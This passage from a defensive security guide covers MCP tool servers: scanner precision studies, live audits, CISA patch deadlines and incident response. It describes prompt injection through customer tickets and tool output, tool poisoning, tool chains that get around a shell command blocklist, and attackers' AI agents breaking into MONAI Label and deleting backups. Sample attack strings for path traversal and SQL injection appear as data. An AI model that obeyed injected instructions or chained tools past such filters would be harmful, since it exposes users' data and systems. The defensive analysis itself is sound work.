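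Server B should also apply the employee's permissions to each query. It currently uses one database account for everybody, so an assistant can read tickets that its user can't. Once tokens identify the employee, the server can limit results to the tickets that person may see. A hijacked assistant could then read only those tickets instead of the whole database.

An injected instruction can make the assistant call a tool beyond its scope, and the client then prompts the employee to approve more access. An employee who sees such prompts every day may approve this one without reading it. The company can reduce this risk by granting the permissions for routine work at the first login, so that later prompts are rare enough to notice. For the overnight agent, the authorisation server should refuse any request for more access.

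## Finding flaws in deployed servers

A server that checks every caller's token can still have flaws in its tools. A company can look for flaws in published records, in the server's code and in the running server's behaviour.

| Method | Server A (public package) | Server B (own code) | Server C (public product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching versions to CVEs | Works if the inventory has the exact version | Finds nothing in the team's own code | Finds the product's known flaws |
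| Advisories and issue trackers | Can reveal flaws without a CVE | None exist outside the company | Often the earliest notice |
| Software bill of materials | Lists the packages it depends on | Lists its libraries | Lists its libraries |
| Static code scan | Possible, since the source is public | Possible, and the team can fix what it finds | Possible, but misses the company's settings |
| Live test | In a sandbox | On a copy with invented tickets | On a copy with test keys |

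Version matching takes few enough resources to run daily, but its accuracy depends on the records. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. It matters most for server B, whose own code will probably never get a CVE number but whose web framework might. If the team saves an SBOM for each build, it can look up which builds contain a newly reported library flaw.

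A static scan reads code without running it, and many static scanners trace a caller's input to a dangerous operation. Suppose server A contained this function:

```python
def read_file(name):
    return open("/work/shop/" + name).read()
```

A path traversal flaw lets a caller who passes `../../home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519` get the developer's login key instead of a project file. A static scanner would report that `name` reaches `open` without a check. A live test would send the path and watch which file the server opens.

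### What version records leave out

Dependency files omit packages started on demand with `npx` or its Python counterpart, `uvx`. The company can find such a package's version in the client's configuration, if the developer pinned one, or in the package cache on the laptop. If server A runs from a container image, the company can generate an SBOM from it, which also covers server A's dependencies.

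Many flaws never reach the CVE system. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) describes a search of the US National Vulnerability Database that returned 116 entries, 35 of which concerned open-source MCP servers. A further search of the advisories and issues of 100 MCP projects brought the total to 53 flaws in 45 servers, so at least 18 flaws, about a third, came from outside the database search. Some of these may have a CVE entry that the search missed, but a team that relies on the same search would miss them too.

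No single database is enough to find all confirmed MCP flaws. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) drew on GitHub's and GitLab's advisories, NVD, OSV and selected security reports. Existing records may also over-represent severe flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 24 validated flaws, of which 14 are critical and only three are rated medium or low. The study suggests that MCP servers' access to files and databases makes their flaws more severe, but people may also report minor flaws less often.

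Even a reported flaw can stay secret for months. Padilla gave maintainers at least 90 days to respond before publishing, and 49 of his 68 advisories were still secret when he wrote his paper. Until an advisory was published, a company running the affected server could have found the flaw only by doing its own testing.

A server hosted by another company can change without a new version number, so version records are least useful for these servers. Padilla's test program, Corvus, requests the tool list twice, at least 30 seconds apart or with a tool call in between, and reports any unannounced difference. Code can also change while its description stays the same, so the customer should date every test result, repeat the tests, and ask the operator to report security fixes. The customer needs the operator's permission for any test that sends hostile input.

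### How reliable the scanners are

*Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scanner reliability. The researchers used AI agents to turn public code repositories into running servers and confirmed through real protocol exchanges that the servers worked. They collected 64,611 different servers, and more than 37,288 of them support testing while running. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, so the ratings can't help a team decide which servers to examine first. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real. The scanners also gave inconsistent results.

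In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five scanners on the same 100 servers. They counted an alert as confirmed only if they could reproduce its predicted effect in a sandbox.

| Scanner | How it works | Alerts | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | Matches rules against source code | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Has a language model examine the code | 191 | 70 | 37% |
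| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | Compares each tool's code with its description | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Language model alone | Reads the whole repository | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| SCAN-MCP | Has a model examine extracted code, then filters its proposals | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. SCAN-MCP is the researchers' own tool, so its score needs independent confirmation. Some of its 26 unconfirmed alerts may be real, because the researchers couldn't test those that needed an unavailable login or storage service.

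The scanners mostly found different flaws. SCAN-MCP confirmed 105 flaws that involve a single tool and AI-Infra-Guard confirmed 70, but they had only 27 in common, which makes 148 in all. The capture-recapture method used for inventories gives an estimated total of 105 × 70 / 27, or about 272, which would mean that the two scanners together missed nearly half. This estimate is rough because the scanners probably don't find flaws independently, but a clean result from one scanner is clearly weak evidence that a server is safe.

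Most scanners also test tools one at a time and miss flaws that arise when an agent combines them. Zha and colleagues describe a server that blocks dangerous shell commands such as `rm`, which deletes files. Its `write_file` tool can save a script containing `rm`, and its `execute_command` tool then runs the script because the command looks harmless. SCAN-MCP reported 20 such chains in the sample, and the researchers confirmed 19. None of the 19 attacks worked when they called only the last tool in the chain. SCAN-MCP checks only combinations of tools on the same server, so it would miss a chain that combines a tool on one server with a shell tool on another.

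Scanners that read only descriptions have even more trouble detecting deliberately malicious servers. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 purpose-built malicious servers. That result is old, but *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also found poor detection when it tested Cisco's scanner using only its offline rules, without a language model. The scanner detected 15.9% of the tampered cases and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the clean ones, so its warnings were no better than chance.

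### What false alerts cost

Suppose a company scans 100 of its servers with AI-Infra-Guard and gets the same 191 alerts and 36.65% precision as in the comparison. If an engineer needs half an hour to check each alert, the cost is:

```text
real flaws            = 191 × 0.3665 ≈ 70
false alerts          = 191 − 70 = 121
time on false alerts  = 121 × 0.5 h = 60.5 h
time per real flaw    = 0.5 h / 0.3665 ≈ 1.4 h
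```

False alerts would take up about a week and a half of one engineer's time. With SCAN-MCP's results, they would take 13 hours.

The half-hour figure is an assumption. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) reports that manual checks of running servers averaged 379 seconds per server (just over six minutes). But it tested packages that start with one command, while an engineer checking server B would first have to set up a test database. A team should time its first 20 alerts and use the average instead.

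A scanner can reduce false alerts by discarding doubtful ones, but it then misses real flaws. When Zha and colleagues turned off SCAN-MCP's filters, it produced 369 more alerts and 44 more confirmed flaws. At half an hour each, the extra alerts would take about 185 hours to check, or 4.2 hours per additional flaw. That may be worthwhile for server C, which holds the keys to many other services, but hardly for a server that only reads public weather data.

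The accuracy of warnings also varies by type. In *Same Name, Different Server*, 79% of the checked warnings about forwarding a caller's token were correct, compared with 38% of those about badly stored secrets. Finding each real command injection flaw takes six checks and three hours in total. Those warnings still deserve attention because a real flaw can give an attacker control of the machine.

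People still need to check the findings of language models used as reviewers. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser describe a scan of more than 19,000 MCP repositories by TrendAI. A first agent reported 17,558 flaws, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. An agent using a different model then reviewed a random 2,287 of these and kept 438. People confirmed 93 of the 438, a precision of 21.2%. In more than half of the 438 cases, the agent had ignored the context, for example by reporting that an attacker could write to a database when the server already allowed its callers to do so.

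TrendAI estimated that the whole collection contains about 770 exploitable flaws, but it mistakenly multiplied the share of sampled alerts that were real, 4.1%, by the number of repositories. Multiplying that share by the number of alerts, roughly 15,000, gives about 610. The true number could be higher, because nobody checked the 1,849 alerts that the last agent discarded.

### A live audit of 414 public servers

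A live test can show how a server behaves with its actual settings. Padilla's July 2026 audit used 34 test modules, of which 13 examined what each server published about itself and 21 were designed to send it requests. He left out the denial-of-service tests to avoid disrupting working servers.

Besides the 380 servers without OAuth, the modules flagged these problems:

| Problem | Servers flagged (of 414) |
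|---|---|
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Tool poisoning: hidden instructions or unannounced changes in tool definitions | 47 |
| Command injection, including injection into database queries | 38 |
| Accepts arguments that its own schema forbids | 31 |
| SSRF | 29 |
| Path traversal or other misuse of resource addresses | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 |
| Exposes tokens or keys | 18 |
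| Signs of supply-chain weakness | 14 |

Most of these findings are unconfirmed alerts. Padilla reviewed by hand only those that scored at least 70 out of 100 for confidence, and he reported 68 vulnerabilities. He hasn't measured the modules' precision. The 47 servers flagged for tool poisoning look doubtful, since *Same Name, Different Server* found no hidden instructions in a far larger set. Some of the 47 may have changed their tool lists for ordinary reasons.

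Some published cases have stronger evidence than others. In `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, a document search tool, Padilla entered `' OR 1=1 --`, which turns a database search into a request for every row. The reply was much larger than usual, which is good evidence of SQL injection. The maintainer released a patch.

The evidence for SSRF in `epwforge` is weaker. When Padilla gave the server the address of Amazon's metadata service, the server took 11.9 seconds to reply instead of 0.3. He concluded that the server could reach the service and that an attacker could get the server's cloud keys. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it may have been waiting for an answer that never came. A company testing its own server can find out by reading the server's outbound traffic log.

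### The 253 vulnerabilities reported in October

On 13 October 2026, Divya's *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* (2026) reported 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers. The figure comes from a paper by Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026), *ToFu*, which introduces a test program of the same name. ToFu tests whether a tool keeps the promises in its own description:

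1. A language model reads the tool's description and selects suitable checks from a fixed set of 74. If the tool takes a file path "within the workspace", one check is that it opens no file elsewhere.
2. The model writes about 11 starting inputs, such as `../../etc/passwd`.
3. A fuzzer, a program that tries many variations of an input, runs the tool for 60 seconds and concentrates on variations that reach new parts of the code.
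4. Fixed rules, rather than the model, judge the results. For Python servers, ToFu records the files, commands and network connections the tool uses. For other servers, it mostly checks whether the tool accepted an input it should have refused.
5. The researchers reproduce each reported flaw and read the code.

ToFu reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers rejected 103 as harmless and removed 152 duplicates, which left 253. This manual review makes the total more trustworthy than a raw scanner count, but most of the flaws are less alarming than the total makes them sound. In 115 cases, a tool returned hostile text unchanged, which is dangerous mainly if another program displays it as a web page. Another 58 flaws let a caller write false entries into a log. The more serious flaws were 64 cases of path traversal, seven of SSRF, five of data leakage and three of command injection. The remaining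 flaw was a temporary file left behind.

The 118 servers are 43% of the 273 that ToFu could test properly. That percentage doesn't apply to MCP servers in general, because the researchers chose Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and many servers couldn't be tested properly without an account or another service. The company can avoid this testing problem with server B by giving its test copy a working database and login.

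Ananto and colleagues also ran five other analysers on the 273 servers. The static analyser CodeQL flagged 95, of which ToFu had flagged 56. A code review by the language model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119, of which ToFu had flagged 71. These programs look for different things, so the overlap doesn't show which is more accurate. Three identical runs of ToFu each reported about 430 possible flaws, but only 342 appeared in all three, so a team should run such a test several times before relying on a clean result.

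Live tests can also do damage. During the experiments, one server deleted files outside its workspace and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened. The company should test copies of servers A, B and C in a sandbox, with no real tickets or provider keys.

### Separating flaws from design risks

Some findings can't be patched because the tool is working as intended. In the ToFu comparison, an analyser called VIPER-MCP reported an exploit in a server whose tool runs AppleScript code. VIPER-MCP had used the tool to run a script that read a system file. ToFu ran the same tool more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running scripts is the tool's documented purpose. The tool is still dangerous, but a patch that stopped it from running scripts would make it useless.

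The same is true when an agent obeys a hidden instruction in a customer's ticket. `search_tickets` should return the full ticket, and no update to server B can ensure that the model ignores the instruction.

A team should record these findings differently. Server B could have all three kinds:

| | Flaw in the code | Configuration error | Design risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | `search_tickets` inserts the caller's text into a database query | The server answers without a token | The agent obeys an instruction in a ticket |
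| Remedy | Change the code or install a patch | Change the settings | Limit the agent's tools, data and network access |
| Where to record it | Vulnerability tracker, under a CVE, advisory or internal number | Vulnerability tracker, marked as configuration | Risk register, with an owner and a review date |
| When to close the entry | The attack fails on the running version | The login test passes | When the company removes the tool or the agent's access to it |

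If the team files the design risk as an ordinary vulnerability, the entry will stay overdue until somebody closes it as unfixable, and then nobody will be responsible for it. The team would make the opposite mistake by accepting path traversal as a risk of using file tools when a few lines of code would prevent it. Mixing the categories also makes totals impossible to compare. TrendAI doesn't count missing authentication as a vulnerability, while Padilla's largest category is servers without OAuth.

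One way to judge a borderline case is to ask whether the server could refuse the harmful request and still do its job. Zha and colleagues reported an attack chain in a widely used browser-automation server, in which an agent could visit an attacker's page, click its upload button and send it a private file from the user's machine. The vendor first called this out of scope, then about two weeks later changed how the server handles file paths. Uploading files is a legitimate function, but the server doesn't need access to every file on the machine to do it, so this belongs in the vulnerability tracker.

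The tool's description is a weaker guide to what counts as a flaw. ToFu reports a flaw when a tool's behavior doesn't match its description, so the tool's developer could avoid some findings by claiming less in the description. A file tool that openly offers access to the whole disk matches its description, but a company may still not want it on a developer's laptop.

Some findings need both a ticket for the flaw in the code and a risk register entry for the design. Padilla found that a server called `frootai` inserted users' text directly into a model's instructions, so a caller could add new ones. The patch neutralises the characters that had made the text look like a separate set of instructions. This fixes the flaw in the code, so the team can close the ticket after a retest. The design risk stays in the register because the model still reads the user's text and could follow an instruction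 in it.

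## Setting deadlines, patching and checking for compromise

After confirming a flaw, a team has to set a deadline for fixing it. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 sets these deadlines for US civilian agencies. Other organisations can start from the same deadlines but need to adjust them somewhat for tool servers.

### What BOD 26-04 requires

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds federal civilian executive branch agencies, but excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the directive applies to contractors only if their contracts require it.

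Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after CISA issued the directive on 10 June. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for the US government, confirms the date and requires cloud providers to follow its own matching rules from the same day. According to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), agencies also have 180 days to set up a process that continuously finds and tags every publicly reachable asset.

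They need those tags because exposure is one of the four inputs that determine a deadline:

| Input | When the answer is yes | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the KEV catalog | CISA has listed the flaw as exploited | CISA |
| Publicly exposed | Untrusted people can reach the server over a public network | The agency |
| Automatable | Attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it | CISA |
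| Total impact | The attacker controls everything the software does, or can read everything on the system | CISA |

Any impact that isn't total counts as partial. CISA publishes its three answers for every CVE. One positive scan is enough to treat a server as exposed. Forward Networks' *Responding to CISA Binding Operational Directive 26-04* points out that a server that appears internal may be reachable through a forgotten forwarding rule.

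The four answers can combine in 16 ways. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists them all, and this table condenses them:

| Flaw | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not automatable, partial impact | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, total impact | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days + forensic check |
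| Automatable, partial impact | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Automatable, total impact | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days + forensic check | 3 days + forensic check |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, whenever that is. In the forensic check, the agency looks for signs that an attacker has already got in. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* notes that deadlines are counted in calendar days, so an agency has until Monday to fix a flaw listed on Friday with a three-day deadline.

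### The deadlines for the example servers

Suppose servers B and C both contain a web library with a newly published flaw. Attackers can automate the attack, and it gives them total control. Server C counts as exposed despite its key. If the flaw isn't in the KEV catalog, the company has 3 days to fix server C and 60 to fix server B.

If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, both servers get a three-day deadline and a forensic check. Server B's remaining time could suddenly drop from 50 days to three, so the team should test the patch early even when the deadline is distant.

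Some of the table's results are harder to defend, such as the one for the critical MCP Inspector flaw, which let a malicious web page run programs on a developer's laptop. The flaw probably counts as not automatable, because the Inspector wasn't reachable from the internet and the attack needed a developer to visit the page. The table's deadline for the repair is therefore the next major upgrade, unless the flaw is in the catalog.

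### Two deadlines for one LiteLLM flaw

The catalog and the table can set different deadlines. CISA listed CVE-2026-59822, the LiteLLM flaw that let callers in with invented tokens, on 2 September 2026. Digital Matters gives the due date as 16 September, 14 days later. CISA's ratings of 9 July, in the MITRE record, describe the flaw as automatable with partial impact. The table allows only three days for a flaw with those ratings on an exposed server.

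The likely reason is that the catalog has one due date per flaw, while the directive's deadline also depends on the server. The table gives fourteen days for a server that isn't exposed. Kestra's flaw, listed on the same day with a three-day deadline, fits this explanation if CISA rated it automatable with total impact, because the table then gives three days whether or not the server is exposed. However, the older BOD 22-01 normally allowed two weeks for recent flaws, and CISA may have kept that default until agencies had to use the new table.

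Under either explanation, a company that copied the catalog's date would have set its deadline for an exposed gateway 11 days too late. Companies should calculate their own deadline for each server and use the catalog's date only as an outer limit.

It also had no reason to wait for CISA to list the flaw. Before September, the table set a 14-day deadline for an exposed gateway. Counted from 8 July, when the CVE record named the fixed version, that deadline was 22 July, six weeks before the listing.

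The partial rating is misleading for a gateway because it describes control over LiteLLM itself, and an attacker could also call the tools behind it. The severity score in MITRE's record likewise assumes no effect on other systems, but most of the damage an attacker could do through a tool server is to those systems.

### Adapting the table to tool servers

Two of the table's inputs work badly for server B. It isn't publicly exposed, but customers write the tickets that its agents read. If `search_tickets` had an SQL injection flaw, a customer could hide an instruction in a ticket, and the assistant could pass the attacker's text to the flawed tool.

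The KEV input doesn't work for flaws in the team's own code, because they have no CVE numbers and CISA can't list them even if attackers are using them. The table requires a forensic check only for listed flaws, so it would never require the team to check server B for a break-in through that code.

A local policy could use broader criteria for the four inputs. The author inferred the right-hand column below from these gaps and from FedRAMP's rules. Neither CISA nor FedRAMP has proposed it as a whole.

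| Input | CISA's test | Suggested local test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited | The flaw is in the KEV catalog | Also yes after a credible report of attacks, or signs of one in the company's own logs |
| Exposed | Strangers can connect over a public network | Also yes if outside content can reach the server through an agent or a browser |
| Automatable | CISA's rating | The same; without a rating, yes unless there is evidence against it |
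| Total impact | Full control of the software, or access to everything on the system | Also yes if a caller could use every tool or read stored credentials |

FedRAMP already requires cloud providers to assume a flaw is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. They must also judge whether each flaw is likely reachable over the internet, which FedRAMP says goes further than the directive's exposure test.

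Suppose the SQL injection flaw exposes every ticket, so its impact is total. Under CISA's table, server B has a 60-day deadline if the flaw is automatable and no deadline if it isn't. Under the local policy, the deadline is three days, or 14 if the team decides that attackers can't reliably automate this route. Three days is safer because an attacker can easily submit hundreds of tickets, even though models sometimes ignore hidden instructions. Either local deadline is better than 60 days.

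A bigger problem is that many agents read some outside text, so the policy may count nearly every internal server as exposed and no longer help the team decide what to fix first. The company can limit this by using separate agents for internal and outside material, so that servers used only by the internal agents keep the longer deadlines. If there are still too many urgent repairs, the team should start with servers that can run commands or change data.

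Companies also don't have to adopt CISA's deadlines. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule every organisation should follow. A small company might reasonably allow five days instead of three, provided it disconnects the server in the meantime.

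### AI software in the KEV catalog

AI software has been in the catalog since May 2025, when CISA added LangFlow, the agent builder. Digital Matters counts 11 AI entries before the LiteLLM listing of September 2026, and attributes six entries to LangFlow and three to LiteLLM. These are some of the main additions:

| Added | Software | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | LangFlow | Run code without logging in |
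| 8 May 2026 | LiteLLM | Read the gateway's database and get at its credentials |
| 2 September 2026 | LiteLLM | Call tools without a valid key |
| 2 September 2026 | Kestra | Run commands without logging in |
| 18 November 2026 | LiteLLM | Run code through a test function |
| 23 November 2026 | MONAI Label | Write files on the server |

With the later additions, the total is at least 15. On 5 December 2026, 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 catalog entries with a due date, so AI software makes up about 1%. This share is a poor measure of the risk to tool servers, because most of these servers are small packages or private code whose flaws rarely get CVE numbers.

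Ordinary libraries can matter more to such servers. eSecurity Planet reports that the September batch also included Starlette, a Python web framework. MCP's official Python library uses Starlette, so server B could contain a listed flaw even though it is unknown outside the company. A software bill of materials would show this within minutes.

### Attackers' agents and the MONAI Label flaw

In November 2026 Amazon described attackers whose AI agents found an unknown flaw on their own. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source program for automated security testing. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they took about 11 minutes to go from mapping MONAI Label, an application for labeling medical images, to writing files on its server.

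The 11 minutes cover only part of the break-in, because the attackers gained full control in a later session (Reed, 2026, *SecBlog Weekly 013*). Most of the campaign failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, describes two failed break-in attempts, one that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. The MONAI Label flaw then worked against a second university.

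The dates matter more for deadlines than the 11 minutes do:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | The campaign begins |
| 10 September | Amazon finds the attackers' own server open to the internet |
| 18 November | MONAI Label's maintainers publish an advisory |
| 22 November | They release the fix |
| 23 November | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |
| 26 November | Federal agencies' deadline |

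An agency that met the deadline could still have been open to attack for 11 weeks, and no patching schedule could have prevented that because there was no patch. Restricting network access and requiring a login could have prevented it, but MONAI Label ships with authentication turned off. One campaign is limited evidence, but it supports taking both measures before any flaw is known.

The long delay is also a reason to keep logs for longer. A university with 30 days of logs would have had no record of September by the time it learned of the flaw, and 90 days would have been just enough.

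Reed also found that CISA's rating in the CVE record still listed no exploitation of the MONAI Label flaw, even though the agency had added the flaw to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Automated tools should therefore check the catalog itself.

Amazon warned that such agents can finish before many security teams have examined the first alert. Reed suggests automating containment steps that are easy to undo, such as isolating a machine, and leaving irreversible ones to a person. Server B never needs to start a command shell, so software could cut its network connection whenever it does.

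### Repairing a server

When a fix exists, the team can work through four steps. If the table requires a forensic check, the team should save the evidence first, because an upgrade can overwrite files and a restart clears memory.

1. **Test.** Run the new version on a copy with invented data. Try one normal task, repeat the login tests and compare the tool list with the approved one, since a security release may also add tools.
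2. **Update.** Install the new version. For server A, this means changing the image hash in the developers' configuration and in the approved list, and removing the old hash so that nobody can start the vulnerable version again.
3. **Restart.** A stdio server keeps running the old code until its client closes it, which could take weeks on a laptop that only goes to sleep. Device management software can ask users to restart the client and force a restart shortly before the deadline. For server C, the team must restart every copy behind the load balancer.
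4. **Verify.** Check what is running, then confirm on a test copy that the attack no longer works.

For server A in its container, this command lists the image and start date of each running copy:

```text
docker ps --no-trunc --format "{{.Image}}  {{.CreatedAt}}"
```

Any line with the old hash indicates a vulnerable server. Laptops that are switched off won't respond, so the team should count them as unfixed and can block them from the MCP gateway until they report the new version.

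If the upgrade breaks something and the team reverts to the old version, the server is vulnerable again. The team then has to protect it as if no patch existed.

### When there is no patch

MONAI Label's users waited four days after the advisory for a fix, and users of the abandoned Puppeteer server will never get one. The table is little help in these cases because CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch, as Wiley Rein notes. In its catalog entries, however, CISA tells agencies to stop using a product if no mitigation exists, according to Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026).

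The choice depends on how much of the server people still need:

| Measure | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | People need all its functions, but only from a few machines | Take server C off the internet and require the VPN |
| Disable the tool | The flaw is in one function | Remove `fetch_attachment` from server B |
| Retire the server | Nobody maintains it, or another server does the same job | Replace the old Puppeteer server |

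The team must disable a tool on the server or at the gateway, because an attacker can still call a tool that is only hidden from the model. Functions that aren't tools can be blocked the same way. For the LiteLLM flaw of 18 November, Networks Asia advises blocking outside access to the vulnerable test function until the patch is installed.

Isolation can also extend the deadline. If server C has an automatable flaw with total impact that isn't in the catalog, taking the server off the internet moves the deadline from three days to 60. Once the flaw is in the catalog, isolation doesn't change the deadline. FedRAMP goes further and lets cloud providers leave some flaws not fully repaired if they have made those flaws unreachable from the internet or impossible to exploit automatically. For server B, such an exemption should also require that no agent can carry outside text to the flaw.

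A policy needs to specify when the time allowed for fixing a flaw starts. The US tax agency, the IRS, counts from when the vendor releases a fix. That is fair to the people who install patches, but it sets no deadline for flaws that don't have a fix. A company could set two deadlines, one for isolating the server or disabling the tool, counted from when the company learns of the flaw, and one for the repair, counted from when a fix exists.

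The *Binding Operational Directive* (2026) from Maryland's Department of Information Technology (DoIT) shows how to keep cases from staying unresolved. After a report of a flaw in a public-facing system, an agency normally has seven days to patch the flaw, disconnect the system, request an extension or formally accept the risk. Each extension or accepted risk should have a named person and an end date.

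To retire a server, the team should stop it, revoke its credentials, and remove it from the approved list and client configurations. Otherwise a coding agent may start the package again.

### After finding an exposed server

Suppose an outside scan finds server B on the internet because somebody forwarded a port to it three weeks ago. It requires no login, so any stranger could have read or edited tickets. The team should act in this order:

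1. **Preserve the logs.** Turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs of the server, the database, the gateway and the firewall to another machine. This takes minutes. If there are signs that someone ran code, also save the contents of memory.
2. **Cut access.** Remove the forwarding rule and confirm from outside that the server no longer answers. The machine should stay on, because shutting it down erases the memory.
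3. **Replace the credentials.** Revoke the database password and issue a new one. Tickets may contain passwords too, and a stranger could have read them.
4. **Review the tool calls.** Examine every call from the day the port opened to the moment it closed.

CISA's guidance for its forensic check follows a slower timetable, which Inside Privacy sets out in hours from the KEV listing:

| Hours | Task |
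|---|---|
| 0–2 | Decide whether the flaw requires the check, and call in the response team |
| 2–24 | Save memory and other short-lived data, then patch |
| 6–24 | Contain the affected systems |
| 24–48 | Look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems, lasting footholds and stolen data |
| 48–72 | Write a report with a timeline and recommended next steps |

The guidance calls for coordinating containment with evidence collection, partly to avoid alerting the attacker. That makes sense when an intruder may already control several systems. But on server B, waiting six hours would leave customer data open to everyone, and adding a firewall rule would not destroy evidence.

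A review of the calls might turn up lines like these:

```text
Time         Source        Tool            Arguments
1 Dec 09:14  10.20.1.31    search_tickets  text="failed login", days=7
1 Dec 22:41  203.0.113.9   search_tickets  text="", days=3650
1 Dec 22:43  203.0.113.9   edit_ticket     ticket=48113
```

The first call comes from a support laptop. The second comes from an outside address and requests every ticket from the past ten years. Some routers replace the caller's address with their own, so the address may not show where a call came from. In that case, the team can compare the server's log with the clients' logs. A call that no company client recorded probably came from an outsider.

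The third call still needs attention after the server is closed, because the attacker may have written a hidden instruction into ticket 48113 that an assistant could follow weeks later from inside the network. The team should restore or check every ticket edited from an unknown source before letting agents read those tickets again.

If server B's database account can delete tables, the company should keep backups somewhere that account can't reach. Reed describes a separate group of criminals whose agent deleted 180 tables at a bicycle retailer, including its backup tables.

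If the logs are missing or cover only part of the three weeks, the team should assume that strangers read everything the server could reach, and ask the lawyers whether the company has to notify customers. If someone ran code on the machine, rebuilding it from a clean image is safer than trying to remove what they left.

### Measuring the programme

The most common measure is the share of flaws fixed on time. An incomplete inventory inflates this share, because overdue flaws on servers the company doesn't know about aren't counted.

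Suppose a flaw affects 20 known servers and the team fixes 18 by the deadline. The reported rate is 90%. If the inventory contains only 76% of the company's servers and the missing ones are equally likely to have the flaw, about six more servers are vulnerable:

```text
affected servers          = 20 / 0.76 ≈ 26.3
fixed on time, reported   = 18 / 20 = 90%
fixed on time, estimated  = 18 / 26.3 ≈ 68%
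```

This assumes that nobody fixed the unknown servers. A few may have updated themselves, so 68% is a cautious estimate. The company should report both figures, since the difference shows how much it could gain from a better inventory.

The average repair time can mislead in a similar way. If nine repairs took two days each and a tenth is still open after 90 days, the average for closed tickets is two days. Reporting the age of the oldest open flaw alongside the average makes the delay visible. Repair time should be measured until someone has verified the running version, because a closed ticket may only mean that the patch was available.

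Tenable cites a Verizon report in which the share of vulnerabilities fully fixed was lower in 2025 than the 38% recorded in 2024. A team that reports fixing 90% should therefore first check whether it left out sleeping laptops, accepted risks and servers without an owner.

Other figures are useful for tool servers in particular:

| Measure | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|
| Days from a server's first exposure to its discovery | Outside scans are too rare |
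| Share of exposed servers whose logs cover the whole exposure | The company couldn't rule out a theft |
| Share of accepted risks past their end date | Temporary exceptions have become permanent |
| Share of servers that passed a login test in the past month | Nobody has checked whether authentication still works |

The number of flaws found is a poor target because it rises when a team starts using a better scanner and falls when the team stops scanning.
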